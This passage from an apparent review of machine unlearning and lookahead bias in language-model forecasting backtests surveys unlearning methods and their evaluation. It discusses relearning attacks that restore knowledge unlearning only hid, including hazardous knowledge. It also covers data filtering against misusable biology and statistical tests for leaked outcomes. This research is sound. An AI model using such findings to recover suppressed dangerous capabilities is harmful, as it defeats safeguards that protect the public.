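where U is the unlearning method. The right-hand side is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set, which researchers often call the oracle. For a large language model the oracle usually doesn't exist. As *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) explains, researchers therefore rely on substitutes, checking that the model does badly on the forget set and well on everything else.

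A retrained model could still predict some outcomes, such as Finland's accession to NATO, without having read about them, so poor performance is not really the goal. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a stricter aim called deep unlearning, under which the model must also be unable to infer the removed fact from what it retains. That makes sense for a dangerous recipe, but it would ruin a backtest, which is meant to test how well the model infers outcomes from earlier information.

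Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without mentioning scores. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, would the weights after unlearning be predictably different? If so, they still carry the answer. With Y for the answer and θ for the original weights, removal requires

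I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. In a backtest, that corresponds to the unpredictable part of an outcome, which Sarkar and Vafa call ε.

### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, for example to make "2023" less probable after "Finland joined NATO in". Nothing tells the procedure when to stop, because the error, −ln p, grows without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero, and the same weights also serve other text. A variant called gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set and minimises

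−(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

where α sets how strongly to protect other knowledge.

This can make the right answer suspiciously improbable. If a model gives 2023 a far lower probability than 2022 or 2024, anyone who sees the probabilities can guess which year it was trained to avoid, so the weights still contain the answer by Deeb and Roger's definition. Maximum-entropy unlearning avoids this by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. But a retrained model wouldn't produce an even spread either. A forecaster without hindsight might give an event a probability of 0.70, while a model trained to be uninformative about it would give something closer to 0.50.

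Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the weights to move the activations in certain layers in a random direction for passages in the forget set, while keeping them close to the original model's for passages in the retain set. The later layers then receive noise instead of the usual signal when the prompt concerns a forgotten subject.

Model editing changes one fact at a time. It finds the weights that seem to link a subject to an answer, then rewrites them so that the same subject leads to a different answer. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tests whether the old answer is still in the model by learning prompts while leaving the edited weights unchanged. The learned prompts, including one in ordinary text, could bring back facts from before the edit. This suggests that an edit does not overwrite the only copy of a fact, which fits earlier evidence that a model can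 reach the same fact by several routes.

### Testing whether the information is gone

The easiest way to test whether a model has forgotten something is to ask about it differently. Deeb and Roger describe a model that had supposedly forgotten the world of Harry Potter but revealed information about it when researchers changed the format of the questions. One can also train a probe to detect the answer in the model's activations, but a probe that finds nothing proves little, because activations show only what the network computes for one prompt and the weights may hold more. For example, probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, yet some prompts still extract the information.

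Researchers can also train the model briefly on the material it was meant to forget and measure how quickly its performance returns. Fast recovery suggests that the information was never removed, but the extra training may simply have taught it again. It is unclear how fast recovery must be to distinguish between the two.

Deeb and Roger found a way around this problem. They took a set of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and trained a model to forget all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining shouldn't teach the model the held-out facts. If its accuracy on them still rises, the answers must have been hidden in the weights, and the retraining made them accessible again.

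They used Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing in each. Three collections covered things the model had learned in pre-training: the years of events, general exam questions, and questions related to dangerous knowledge. The fourth consisted of birthdays of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, or by training on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain text, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass by forgetting only one format. They measured

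recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For everything learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, at settings where unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger also applied RMU to the event years more aggressively, until the model's accuracy on knowledge it should have kept fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

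The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which still recovers about 79% of the original model's margin above guessing.

To check the method, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, so the retraining itself taught it little. They also built a model in which they knew the information was hidden, by changing only the first half of its layers to teach it the birthdays and only the second half to unlearn some of them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

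In the main experiment, however, the birthdays mostly stayed forgotten after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, with recovery rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts taught through fine-tuning, so their results may overstate how well unlearning removes facts learned in pre-training, which are the ones that matter in a backtest.

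The test can show that facts are still in the weights, but it can't show that they have been removed. Facts it doesn't recover may still be there, for example if the model stores each one in a different place.

### Methods that hold up better

Some newer methods are harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that the usual methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. Its own method also changes weaker patterns, and those changes largely survive it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that resistance to relearning depends on which weights move, not how far they move overall. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent but fell short of retraining. That test used TOFU, a benchmark built on fictitious people, so Deeb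 and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts applies to it. A survey from July 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show most clearly why it is hard to make a model forget by changing its weights. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two were practically indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, which showed that its weights had kept something its outputs did not reveal.

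Lee and colleagues also trained a third model to copy the oracle, starting from random weights. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Training a new model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it passes on only what the outputs contain. The researchers therefore tried distillation without an oracle. They suppressed the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The new networks relearned the ability far more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle.

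A full distillation costs about as much as training from scratch. The researchers therefore developed a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

where β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 nothing of the old weights remains. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On Gemma 2 2B, a published Google model, it was less convincing. Resistance improved, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by about 4.9%, perhaps because the repair used so little text.

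This is probably the best evidence that one can remove something from a trained model without filtering its original training data. It would not obviously help a backtest, because distillation discards only what the unlearned model's outputs don't show. If hindsight still affects that model's forecasts, the new network learns to make the same forecasts.

### Leaving the text out in the first place

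Filtering the data before training gives a standard of comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered pre-training data to keep out biological knowledge that could be misused. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

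The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse on the unwanted subject and showed no apparent loss elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. One of those protections, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, wore off quickly even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

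Adding false information worked much less well. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong documents about the subject into the last stage of training, hoping to replace the knowledge with errors. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The result suggests that training a model on invented outcomes may not remove hindsight either.

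The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a weakness, because someone could supply the dangerous text through a search tool. This ability is an advantage in a backtest, where the model should not have the outcome in its weights but should make full use of the documents the researcher supplies.

### Why a date is not a list of facts

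All of these methods need someone to specify what the model should forget. This is feasible for a single event. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) does it for four topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials, and one could write a fairly complete set of questions about either. "Everything after 2015" is harder to specify because it includes both facts and patterns that aren't stated in any sentence, such as how often a company's name appears near words like "innovative" or "bankrupt".

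Choosing what a model should forget is hard even for a single song. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the forget set when someone asks a developer to stop a model from reciting a particular work. They found pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. The lyrics appeared across the web in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Text that matches a song can also come from an earlier source. About a fifth of a song by The Weeknd matched text in a collection that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

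Jha and colleagues tried to make models forget 50 works at a time, using search programs to find the text to forget. With one such program and one unlearning method, the number of passages that a model could recite from those works fell by 21% on average across six models. It fell by 23% for works that nobody had asked to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 29% and 51%, so the model lost a larger share of the passages it was meant to keep. Using the exact test passages as the text to forget nearly eliminated recitation of the requested works, but it also suppressed many other passages and made some models less capable. These works all had a known text, whereas nobody has a full text of "what changed after 2015" to use for unlearning.

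Defining the forget set by publication date instead would include recent articles about earlier events. An article from 2019 may be mostly about the 2008 financial crisis, and unlearning it would target knowledge that a forecaster in 2015 could legitimately use. The forget set could also be too large for unlearning to remain a small correction to a finished model. Merchant and Levy point out that much of the text used to train current models is recent, so for an early cutoff the forget set could be a large part of the corpus.

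The weights also don't seem to store facts from different years separately. *PRISM Edit* (2026) traces how models answer questions about facts that change over time, and finds that early layers retrieve information about the subject regardless of the date, which later layers then adjust to fit the period. *TARDIS* (2025) does find some structure to work with. It shifts a model's activations towards the language of another period, which improves accuracy on text from that period by up to 19.2%. But this improvement doesn't show that the model has lost later facts, and the shift doesn't change the weights.

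Even a perfect unlearning method would have to be run again for every as-of date, so a monthly backtest over ten years would need 120 unlearned models. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, for example, so a model may use that fact in a forecast set in June 2023 but not in one set in January. Zhang and Stadie conclude from this that unlearning is the wrong tool, and that models should instead learn which facts they may use at each date. Li and colleagues, who developed FINCAD, raise the same problem for their ranking of eleven models, each of which would need separate unlearning for every share and date.

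Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, also train models to comply with a cutoff rather than erase what they know. The models learn to criticise answers to dated questions, saying whether each answer uses information from after the cutoff and why. This cut the average leakage rate by about 42 percentage points in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 38 in one with 14 billion. The effect is large, but the training suppresses the later information without removing it. The measure is also awkward for forecasting because, on questions about a single event, it counts any answer that matches the true outcome as leakage, even if the model forecast it without using later information.

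### An attempt to delete one year

Ye tried unlearning by date, but with small models that predict share price volatility rather than language models. Each model trains on five years of data and ranks about 480 large US companies by how much their share prices will fluctuate over the next five days. Retraining one takes 3 to 18 minutes, so Ye could build the oracle (a model retrained without the data to be forgotten) every time, which is impossible with a leading language model. Ye compared 3,200 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on all the data and the other trained without a particular year.

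Every number here has a date, but it still wasn't obvious what deleting 2020 should mean. A share's return on a day in March 2020 is part of the outcome that the program learns to predict from the days before. It is also in the 64-day price history behind later predictions and in averages calculated from those prices, and it may have influenced earlier decisions about how to design the program. Deleting every example that directly used 2020 data removed about 25% more examples than deleting only those with an outcome in 2020. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) likewise begins by identifying every training example that a deleted interval affects. This is much harder with text, because a later article can describe a 2020 event without giving a date.

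In one comparison, an oracle model that had never seen data from 2020 still ranked the companies' volatility in that year with a correlation of 0.51, against 0.55 for the model that had trained on that data. Most of what the trained model appeared to know about 2020 was general skill. A method that pushed its predictions for 2020 towards random noise therefore made it less like the oracle, and also lowered its correlation in a later test year from 0.49 to 0.42.

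Ye measures success by closure, which is 0 if the model's error on the deleted year hasn't moved and 1 if it matches the oracle's. Plain gradient ascent broke down every time. The best method trained on the retained data while pushing the error on 2020 up to a fixed limit. The table shows its results in the three types of program that forecast well, over four training periods:

| Type of program | Closure | Cost compared with retraining |
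|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 0.74–1.18 | 0.4 |
| Transformer | 1.12–1.36 | 0.4 |
| SegRNN | 0.44–0.79 | 0.2 |

Only the TSMixer results stayed close to the oracle throughout. Ye attributes this to luck, because the fixed limit happened to be near the oracle's error for that program and year. It would have overshot in calmer years. None of the four methods tested could find the right stopping point by itself, and a method that did well on one type of program often did badly on another.

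Checking the result was no easier. For calm years, a model trained on the year and an oracle trained without it often behaved so similarly that a test could barely distinguish them. If a test finds no trace of a year, the unlearning may have worked, or the model may have learned little from that year in the first place. Ye advises comparing each unlearned model with an oracle for the same program and training period. This is practical when retraining takes a few minutes, but a researcher who had such an oracle for a language model could run the backtest on it and would not need unlearning.

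## What a model's answers can and cannot show about its memory

Without a retrained model for comparison, researchers usually have to use a language model's answers to judge how much its forecasts rely on memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the answers alone are not enough to determine this.

### One answer, two explanations

A researcher might want to know whether a model trained only on information up to time t, with weights θ(I_t), would have predicted that US economic growth in some past quarter would exceed 2.5%. That model isn't available, so the researcher has only the answer the full model gives when prompted to ignore everything after time t.

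The proof needs two premises. The first is that for every possible answer, some set of weights would produce it, which is hard to dispute for a network with billions of weights and a question with two answers. The second is that the researcher assumes nothing about how the prompt's effect relates to the missing model. A prompt changes how the full model uses its weights, so from outside it looks as if a different set of weights had answered the plain question. If those weights behaved like θ(I_t), the prompt would have worked, but nobody can observe whether they do.

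Suppose the full model answers "yes". The model trained only up to t might have answered "yes" or "no", and the full model's answer to the prompt would be the same in either case, so a researcher cannot use it to work out which is true. The proof also covers probabilities and any number of further prompts, even if the researcher chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers.

A good forecast may come from skill or from recalling the outcome. A bad forecast is no more informative, because the model may have forecast without recalling the outcome and been wrong, or it may be imitating a forecaster of the period, using what it has read about people's expectations at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that some studies of errors and biases in models' forecasts may have measured such imitation.

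They extend the result to models fine-tuned to forget. A researcher who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the fine-tuning brought the weights close to θ(I_t) or trained the model not to output information it still stores. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model was almost exactly the second case, since only further training revealed the Korean ability that its outputs had not shown. Lopez-Lira and colleagues likewise think that verifying that a model has forgotten requires looking inside it.

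The proof is sound, but it shows less than it seems to, because it never uses the fact that the model has memorised anything. It would also apply to a model trained on a single extra day of news, since it allows the missing model to have any weights. Most people would rightly reject the idea that one day of news changes the answer to every question, but they would be assuming something about how the two models are related. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also make such an assumption when they take GPT-4o's implausibly high accuracy as a sign that cutoff instructions usually fail. Answers can therefore be evidence about memory, but only together with an assumption that the answers cannot confirm.

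### What a small sample after the cutoff can show

Many studies run a large backtest and then add a few questions from after the model's cutoff. If accuracy is similar on both, they conclude that memory made no difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why this is weak evidence. When the earlier sample is much larger, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy after the cutoff and n is the number of questions there. With 50 questions and an accuracy of 50%, that is 7.1 percentage points. A fall from 60% to 50% is then only about 1.4 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 1.64. The table shows how often such a test would detect a real fall:

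| Questions after the cutoff | Fall from 60% to 50% | Fall from 55% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 17% |
| 200 | 88% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 94% |

Real samples do worse than this, because the formula assumes that every question is independent, and ten questions about the same election are not. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should use questions from after the cutoff as the main test if they have enough of them, and that if they don't, similar accuracy shows very little.

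### Why recency looks like leakage

A larger sample can establish that accuracy fell after the cutoff, but not why. Zhang and Stadie showed this with the five leading models mentioned earlier, using questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that keeps adding new ones. Every question resolved at least 30 days after the models' stated cutoffs, yet four of the models did better on the older questions. To allow for difficulty, the researchers measured how much better each model's Brier score was than that of human forecasters on the same question. They then split each model's questions at the middle date. The four models' advantage was 0.044 to 0.061 larger on the earlier half. The usual before-and-after check would have counted this difference as leakage.

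With all five models limited to the same questions, from March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The check seems to have detected how much a model's background knowledge had aged between the two halves, an effect that is small over a few months and larger over a year or two.

Zhang and Stadie also take this as support for the stated cutoffs, since a model with later training data should have kept its advantage. But it should have kept it only if the later data came from inside the shared period. A model whose training data ran three months past its stated cutoff, but ended before March 2026, would produce the same pattern, and part of its original difference would be real leakage. Developers' stated cutoffs can be wrong by that much, as the dates for GPT-6 Astra show. It would be quite a coincidence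 if this explained all four results, but the claim that a model "cannot have seen" something still depends on the stated dates being right.

The underlying difficulty is that there are two unknowns:

measured error = honest error − leakage

A model's honest error is the error it would have without outcome information, and it can change with the date because of recency. Measured error is honest error minus leakage, the reduction in error that comes from outcome information. After the cutoff, leakage is zero, so the measured error is the honest error. Before the cutoff, the two can't be separated using the measured error alone. If a model's average Brier score there is 0.15, its honest score could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and the leakage anything from 0 to 0.85. Testing more questions would make the 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow those ranges. Equal scores before and after the cutoff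 don't show that a backtest is clean, because leakage may have lowered a worse honest score to the same level.

### How a partial memory changes the score

To work out which questions leakage affects most, Zhang and Stadie use the formula introduced earlier, in which memory pulls an honest forecast h a fraction w of the way towards the outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Subtracting y from both sides gives the error:

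p − y = (1 − w)(h − y)

The Brier score is the square of this, (1 − w)²(h − y)². Leakage therefore lowers the score by

(h − y)² − (1 − w)²(h − y)² = w(2 − w)(h − y)².

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4, the event happens and w is 0.3. The forecast becomes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58, which still looks uncertain. But the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.176, a reduction of 51%, because the error shrinks by 30% and the score squares it.

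Leakage is therefore small when the outcome was easy to predict or when hardly anyone wrote about it. For this reason, Zhang and Stadie consider an average contamination rate the wrong measure. If a model has partly memorised 10% of the outcomes in a backtest, the results could be nearly sound or badly distorted, depending on whether those outcomes were surprising.

### Measuring leakage with a date or a second model

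Zhang and Stadie accept that scores alone cannot separate leakage from recency, and look for outside information that can. A known training cutoff is one possibility. Background knowledge should go stale gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. Just before and just after that date, the honest error should be almost the same, so it cancels when one subtracts one side from the other:

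jump in measured error at the cutoff = leakage just before the cutoff

Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It assumes that nothing else changes abruptly on that date, that the date is right, and that the model cannot search the web.

The method only measures leakage near the cutoff, where it may be unusually small. Little has been written yet about events from the last few weeks before a cutoff, and earlier news had already made some outcomes just after it nearly certain. Both make the jump smaller. To estimate leakage over a whole backtest, a researcher would have to extend the curve from after the cutoff back into the past. Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o on programming problems, and for one version of the model the implied correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve used.

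A second model with an earlier cutoff can give an estimate for the whole backtest. This clean model must have trained on none of the outcomes. The calculation, known as difference in differences, is

leakage = change in the tested model's error − change in the clean model's error,

where each change runs from before the tested model's cutoff to after it. For example, if the tested model's Brier score rises from 0.14 to 0.20 and the clean model's from 0.18 to 0.21, the leakage is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. The corrected score for the earlier questions is then 0.17. The two models don't have to be equally good, but their honest scores have to change by the same amount over time.

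That assumption is hard to satisfy. The clean model needs an older cutoff, so its background knowledge is more out of date throughout, and its score may not fall much further from one period to the next. If so, the calculation counts some of the benefit of the tested model's more recent knowledge as leakage. A researcher can check whether the two models' scores move in parallel after both cutoffs, but not whether they would have done so earlier without leakage, because the tested model's score without leakage is unknown for that period.

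Zhang and Stadie also tried a method that needs neither a cutoff date nor a clean model. They asked each question in several wordings, averaged the forecasts to get P, and calculated the covariance between P and Y − P, where Y is the outcome. If partial memories pull the forecasts towards the outcomes, the covariance should be positive, because the outcomes lie further in the direction the forecasts lean. But it is zero for a model that remembers every outcome perfectly, because Y − P is then always zero, and overconfidence can make it negative. On real questions, the result depended on how they corrected for overconfidence, so they use it only as a warning sign.

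### Planting the outcomes

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They took two copies of an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and trained both further on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with AI-written news reports about 988 forecasting questions. One model's reports stated the real outcomes. The other model received the same reports with the outcomes removed, so it gained the same background knowledge without the answers. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its report.

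The two copies scored about the same on questions with no reports. The copy that had seen the outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 lower on questions with one report, about 0.04 lower with 16, and 0.063 lower with 64. This agrees with the Hubble experiments, but here the test used forecasting questions, and both copies had equally recent knowledge.

The advantage was also concentrated on the harder questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 reports, it was 0.010 on the fifth of the questions that were easiest for the other copy and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups. Its largest error was on the hardest questions, where it overestimated the leakage. Forecasts there moved only about 16% of the way to the outcome, compared with about half on easier ones. The model apparently gave less weight to reports of outcomes to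 which it assigned very low probabilities.

The test at the cutoff date also detected the planted outcomes. The jump was 0.052 for the copy that had seen them and 0.012 for the copy that had not, and there was no jump at a false cutoff date four months earlier. But the true effect, averaged over the questions with planted outcomes, was 0.024, less than half the estimated 0.052.

Most of the planted outcomes, 83%, were "no", and the copy trained on them became more inclined to answer "no" to everything. This barely hurt its scores before the cutoff, where about 82% of the correct answers were "no", but worsened them after the cutoff, where 35.5% were "yes". The jump therefore reflected both better scores from memory and worse scores from the bias toward "no". Zhang and Stadie conclude that a jump measures the total effect of contamination at the cutoff and should not be subtracted from a backtest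 as if it were all due to memory.

### What the tests found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie tested the method on real models using programming contest problems, whose solutions appear online after each contest. Compared with models that had later cutoffs, GPT-4o had a jump of 9 percentage points at its own cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5, with nothing significant at the other dates tested. The method worked less well on newer models. GPT-5's result was −11.9 points, which leakage cannot explain. Presumably the comparison models had improved more on later problems than GPT-5 had. The failed assumption was easy to notice here because the result was absurd, but a similar failure in the other direction would look like leakage.

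On forecasting questions, the researchers found one clear signal. They compared ForecastBench's stored forecasts from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the outcomes were known, with GPT-5.5's later answers to the same questions. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The drop was 0.074 after adjusting for a gradual trend, and the largest jump at dates without a cutoff was 0.048.

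This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5's training affected its scores on questions from before the cutoff, but there were only 60 such questions, compared with 339 from after it. DeepSeek-V3.1 was tested as a check because it should have shown no jump at that date. Its estimated jump was 0.031, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.328, so the check could hardly have ruled one out. Another comparison, with models whose cutoffs were in January 2026, estimated GPT-5.5's jump at 0.034, which was not statistically significant. Those models may have memorised many of the same outcomes, which would hide some of the leakage.

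For five other models, the researchers used GPT-5 as the clean model. They chose it before calculating the results, because its forecasts on later questions most resembled those of their main test model, Qwen3.5-35B. In the table, positive numbers mean better scores on the earlier questions. The last column gives the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Model | Difference before and after | After subtracting GPT-5's | Smallest detectable effect |
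|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the corrected figures is significantly above zero. Two are significantly below it, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a perfect match and subtracting its change removed too much. When the researchers instead used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older and weaker model, as the clean model, the figure for Qwen3.5-35B rose from 0.020 to 0.055. The choice of clean model can therefore affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

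These results are only weak evidence against leakage. The planted outcomes lowered Brier scores by 0.024 on average, and leakage of that size would usually escape all five tests. The evidence is weaker still for Qwen3.5-35B, because its developer gives only a year for the cutoff, 2026. The researchers compared questions from before and after July 2025, but the model may have trained on outcomes from both periods, and equally strong leakage in both would cancel out in the comparison.

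### How much leakage do cutoff instructions leave?

The study of cutoff instructions by Li and colleagues compared scores on earlier and later questions, so recency affects its main result. The instruction left 52% of the difference in scores, but this does not show that 52% of the leakage remained.

Even a model that followed the instructions perfectly would have shown a difference, because the later questions lay further from the as-of date. The human forecasters' similar scores on both sets don't rule out this effect, because they had that week's news when they answered. The test also forbids using later background knowledge. A model asked to forecast as of January 2023 should not use information about the summer of 2023, even if its training data didn't include the question's outcome. The 52% therefore reflects a mix of remembered outcomes, later background knowledge and the legitimate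 advantage of a shorter horizon.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The average difference with the instruction was about 0.071, which implies about 0.137 without it. Suppose that recency and the shorter horizon accounted for 0.05 of each difference, similar to what Zhang and Stadie found in models that should have had no leakage. The instruction would then have reduced the leakage from 0.087 to 0.021, leaving 24% of it instead of 52%. The two studies used different questions and scores, so 24% is not an estimate, but the original 52% could easily be too high by this much.

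Li and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 on the same questions from late 2024. They say this controls for recency because both models had the same forecasting horizon of one to three months. But DeepSeek's training data ran to about the end of the period the questions covered, and GPT-5.1's stopped just before it, so DeepSeek was also trained on three more months of ordinary news.

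With GPT-5.1 as the clean model, the difference-in-differences formula gives leakage of 0.088. Between these questions and those from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek's score worsened by 0.094 (from 0.136 to 0.23) and GPT-5.1's by 0.006 (from 0.204 to 0.21). Three months of extra news probably explains only a small part of the 0.088. In Zhang and Stadie's shared five-month period, where none of the models should have had leakage, the differences were at most 0.017, though their margins of error reached about 0.06.

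Li and colleagues also found that scores worsened sharply at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, because they would have affected both models at the same time. Quarterly averages can make three months of gradual worsening look sudden, but these changes are large. So there is strong evidence that remembered outcomes still affect answers despite a cutoff instruction, but weak evidence about how much of their effect remains.

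### Asking for the outcome without the news

Gao and colleagues measure recall more directly. They put the question they asked Llama-3.3-70B about Kodak, which contains no news, to the same model for every company and day in a collection of headlines. Their measure, Lookahead Propensity (LAP), is

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

LAP is close to 1 if the model gives a direction and close to 0 if it answers "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, LAP is almost exactly 1.

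Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the model put nearly all its probability on "unknown" for about 42% of the company-days, while LAP was at least 0.95 for about 23%. Average LAP peaked at 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after the model's cutoff, LAP never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries. The model clearly responds differently to dates from its training period, but LAP measures only whether it commits to an answer, so these results don't show whether its answers were right.

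Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether P(up) − P(down) predicted the actual returns. It did, but only weakly. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference went with a rise in returns of about 3% of a standard deviation. The figure would have been about 80% if the model had remembered the direction every day and returns followed a bell curve. Kodak is therefore far from typical, and on most days with a high LAP the model's answer probably did not come from memory.

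Even a weak memory can contaminate forecasts, so Gao and colleagues test whether the model uses it when it reads the news. They write the forecast as

μ + γLε,

where μ and ε are, as in Sarkar and Vafa's test, the best honest prediction and the unpredictable part of the outcome. L is how much the model remembers about that company and day, which LAP stands for, and γ is how far it uses its memories in forecasts. The error that remains is (1 − γL)ε. If γ is above zero, forecasts should be more accurate where LAP is high.

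To check this, they had the model rate each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and fitted

next day's return = a × rating + b × LAP + c × (rating × LAP) + other terms.

A positive c indicates lookahead bias. A rating one step better was associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when LAP was 0, and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1. The difference is highly statistically significant. In a second application, the model read earnings call transcripts and predicted companies' investment spending two quarters later. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the relationship between predicted and actual spending by about 12%, which was only just statistically significant.

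Market volatility could also explain the result. LAP was highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far, and a good or bad headline probably went with larger moves that year whether or not the model remembered them. The regression accounts for differences in average returns between companies and between dates, but not for news having a stronger effect at some times than at others.

In data from after the cutoff, the interaction c was no longer significant, as Gao and colleagues had predicted. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because LAP was so close to zero in every case that an interaction from any cause could hardly have been detected. It is more informative that the ratings still predicted returns in the same 2024 data, by 0.436 percentage points per step, compared with 0.21 in the earlier period. The model evidently had skill at reading headlines, and its memory was not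 the main reason the ratings worked.

The test can indicate lookahead bias, but it gives no estimate of γ, so a researcher cannot use it to correct a backtest. It also detects only memory of the outcome itself. A model could answer "unknown" about a company's share price on a certain day and still forecast better because it had read how the whole industry fared that year.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

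Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain few very improbable tokens. If membership inference worked for individual forecasts, a researcher could discard the contaminated ones and keep the rest.

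Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, built a trading system on this idea. They calculated five such scores for seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 42,800 short prompts about 50 large US companies between 2019 and mid-2024. In the first version of the paper, they reported that filtering out suspicious signals raised the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11. They re-examined the work after a reviewer's questions and withdrew the claim in the second version. They had charged trading costs to the strategies they compared against but not to their own, and had annualised returns from dates about three weeks apart as if the dates were consecutive. After they corrected these errors, no filter did better than leaving out the weakest model.

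They also found that their combined score perfectly separated dates before each model's cutoff from dates after it. This result was trivial because the score included the time between the date and the cutoff, and they had used the same cutoff to decide which dates counted as "before".

The membership scores failed in a less obvious way, because they reflected how good each model was in general rather than what it had memorised. For each prompt, Roy and colleagues tested whether the scores could distinguish the models whose training period included the prompt's date. The best scores seemed to do so almost perfectly, with a result of 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the models with later cutoffs were also the better ones, and a modern Qwen model assigns almost any English sentence a higher probability than GPT-2 does. Once the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale,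 the results fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

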